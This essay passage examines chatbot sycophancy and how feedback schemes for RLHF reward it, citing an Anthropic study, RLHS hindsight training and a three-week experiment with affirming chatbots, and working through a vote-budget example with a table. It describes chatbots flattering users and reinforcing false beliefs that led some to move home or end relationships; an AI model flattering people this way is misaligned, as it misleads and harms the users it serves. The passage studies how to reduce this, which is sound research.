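Some users in the Anthropic study acted on the chatbot's responses. Those who sent messages it had written sometimes regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations in which users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values received a much lower share of thumbs-up than average.

Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief received a higher share than average. Some of these users had filed documents, moved home or ended relationships because of the belief, and most showed no regret.

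Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the conversations. Signs of regret often helped to identify the first group, so its low ratings aren't surprising. But the second group's ratings are a reason for caution about any plan that relies on people judging answers later. Those users had already seen some of the consequences and still approved, because they hadn't realised that the belief was false.

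### Waiting before voting

Having people spend their feedback budget at the end of the week, as suggested earlier, would delay their votes, let them compare answers and limit how many they could reward. If flattery then received fewer votes, the cause might be the delay or the comparison rather than the limit.

*RLHS* (2025) offers some evidence that hindsight helps even without a limit on votes. It collects feedback after simulating an answer's consequences, whereas ordinary RLHF collects immediate reactions. Models trained with hindsight produced lower immediate satisfaction than models trained the ordinary way, but they did better on ratings given in hindsight and on a measure of actual benefit to the user.

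However, the simulation provides information that a week's wait may not. A reader who clicks on a misleading headline learns within a minute that the article is empty, so even a short delay could reduce approval of clickbait. Someone whose chatbot praised a bad business plan may not find out until a bank turns her down months later. If a chatbot tells someone she was right not to apologise to a friend, she may blame the friend and never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship.

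The longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that time alone doesn't reduce the appeal of flattery. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the affirming chatbot consistently found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it, and their sense that it understood them grew. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they may not have connected this with the chatbot. They rated each conversation straight after it ended and were never asked to judge an old answer again, so the effect of doing so is still unknown.

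Where delay does reduce people's enthusiasm, a budget could increase the effect on their votes. The earlier user had five flattering answers, each worth 6 to her at the time, and two useful ones, each worth 5. By the end of the week she may have found mistakes in two of the flattering answers, which are now worth nothing to her. The other three may still be worth 6 each, or they may have dropped to 3. The table shows flattery's share of her votes if she can like everything she values, and if she has only two votes and gives them to the answers she values most.

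| When she votes | Unlimited likes | Two votes |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 71% | 100% |
| End of the week, with two mistakes found | 60% | 100% |
| End of the week, with two mistakes found and the rest worth 3 | 60% | 0% |

Fading has no effect when likes are unlimited, because she still likes the three answers a little. When she has only two votes, fading changes which answers she votes for. But the budget does harm in the first two rows, where she still values flattery most. So before adding a limit, a developer has to know that a delay reduces the appeal of flattery, or the limit may make the data worse.

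An experiment could separate these effects by dividing people into four groups, who would vote either immediately or at the end of the week, with either unlimited or limited votes. The answers should include confident mistakes and flattery, so that researchers could count the votes for each. If late voters with unlimited votes rewarded no more flattery than those with limited votes, the developer could ask for feedback later without limiting votes.

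Before the vote, the researchers could also tell half of each group which answers were wrong. For the tax advice, they could show the user the rule that the chatbot got wrong. If she still used one of her few votes on that answer, she would show that she valued the reassurance itself. A longer wait or a smaller budget would probably not change her vote.
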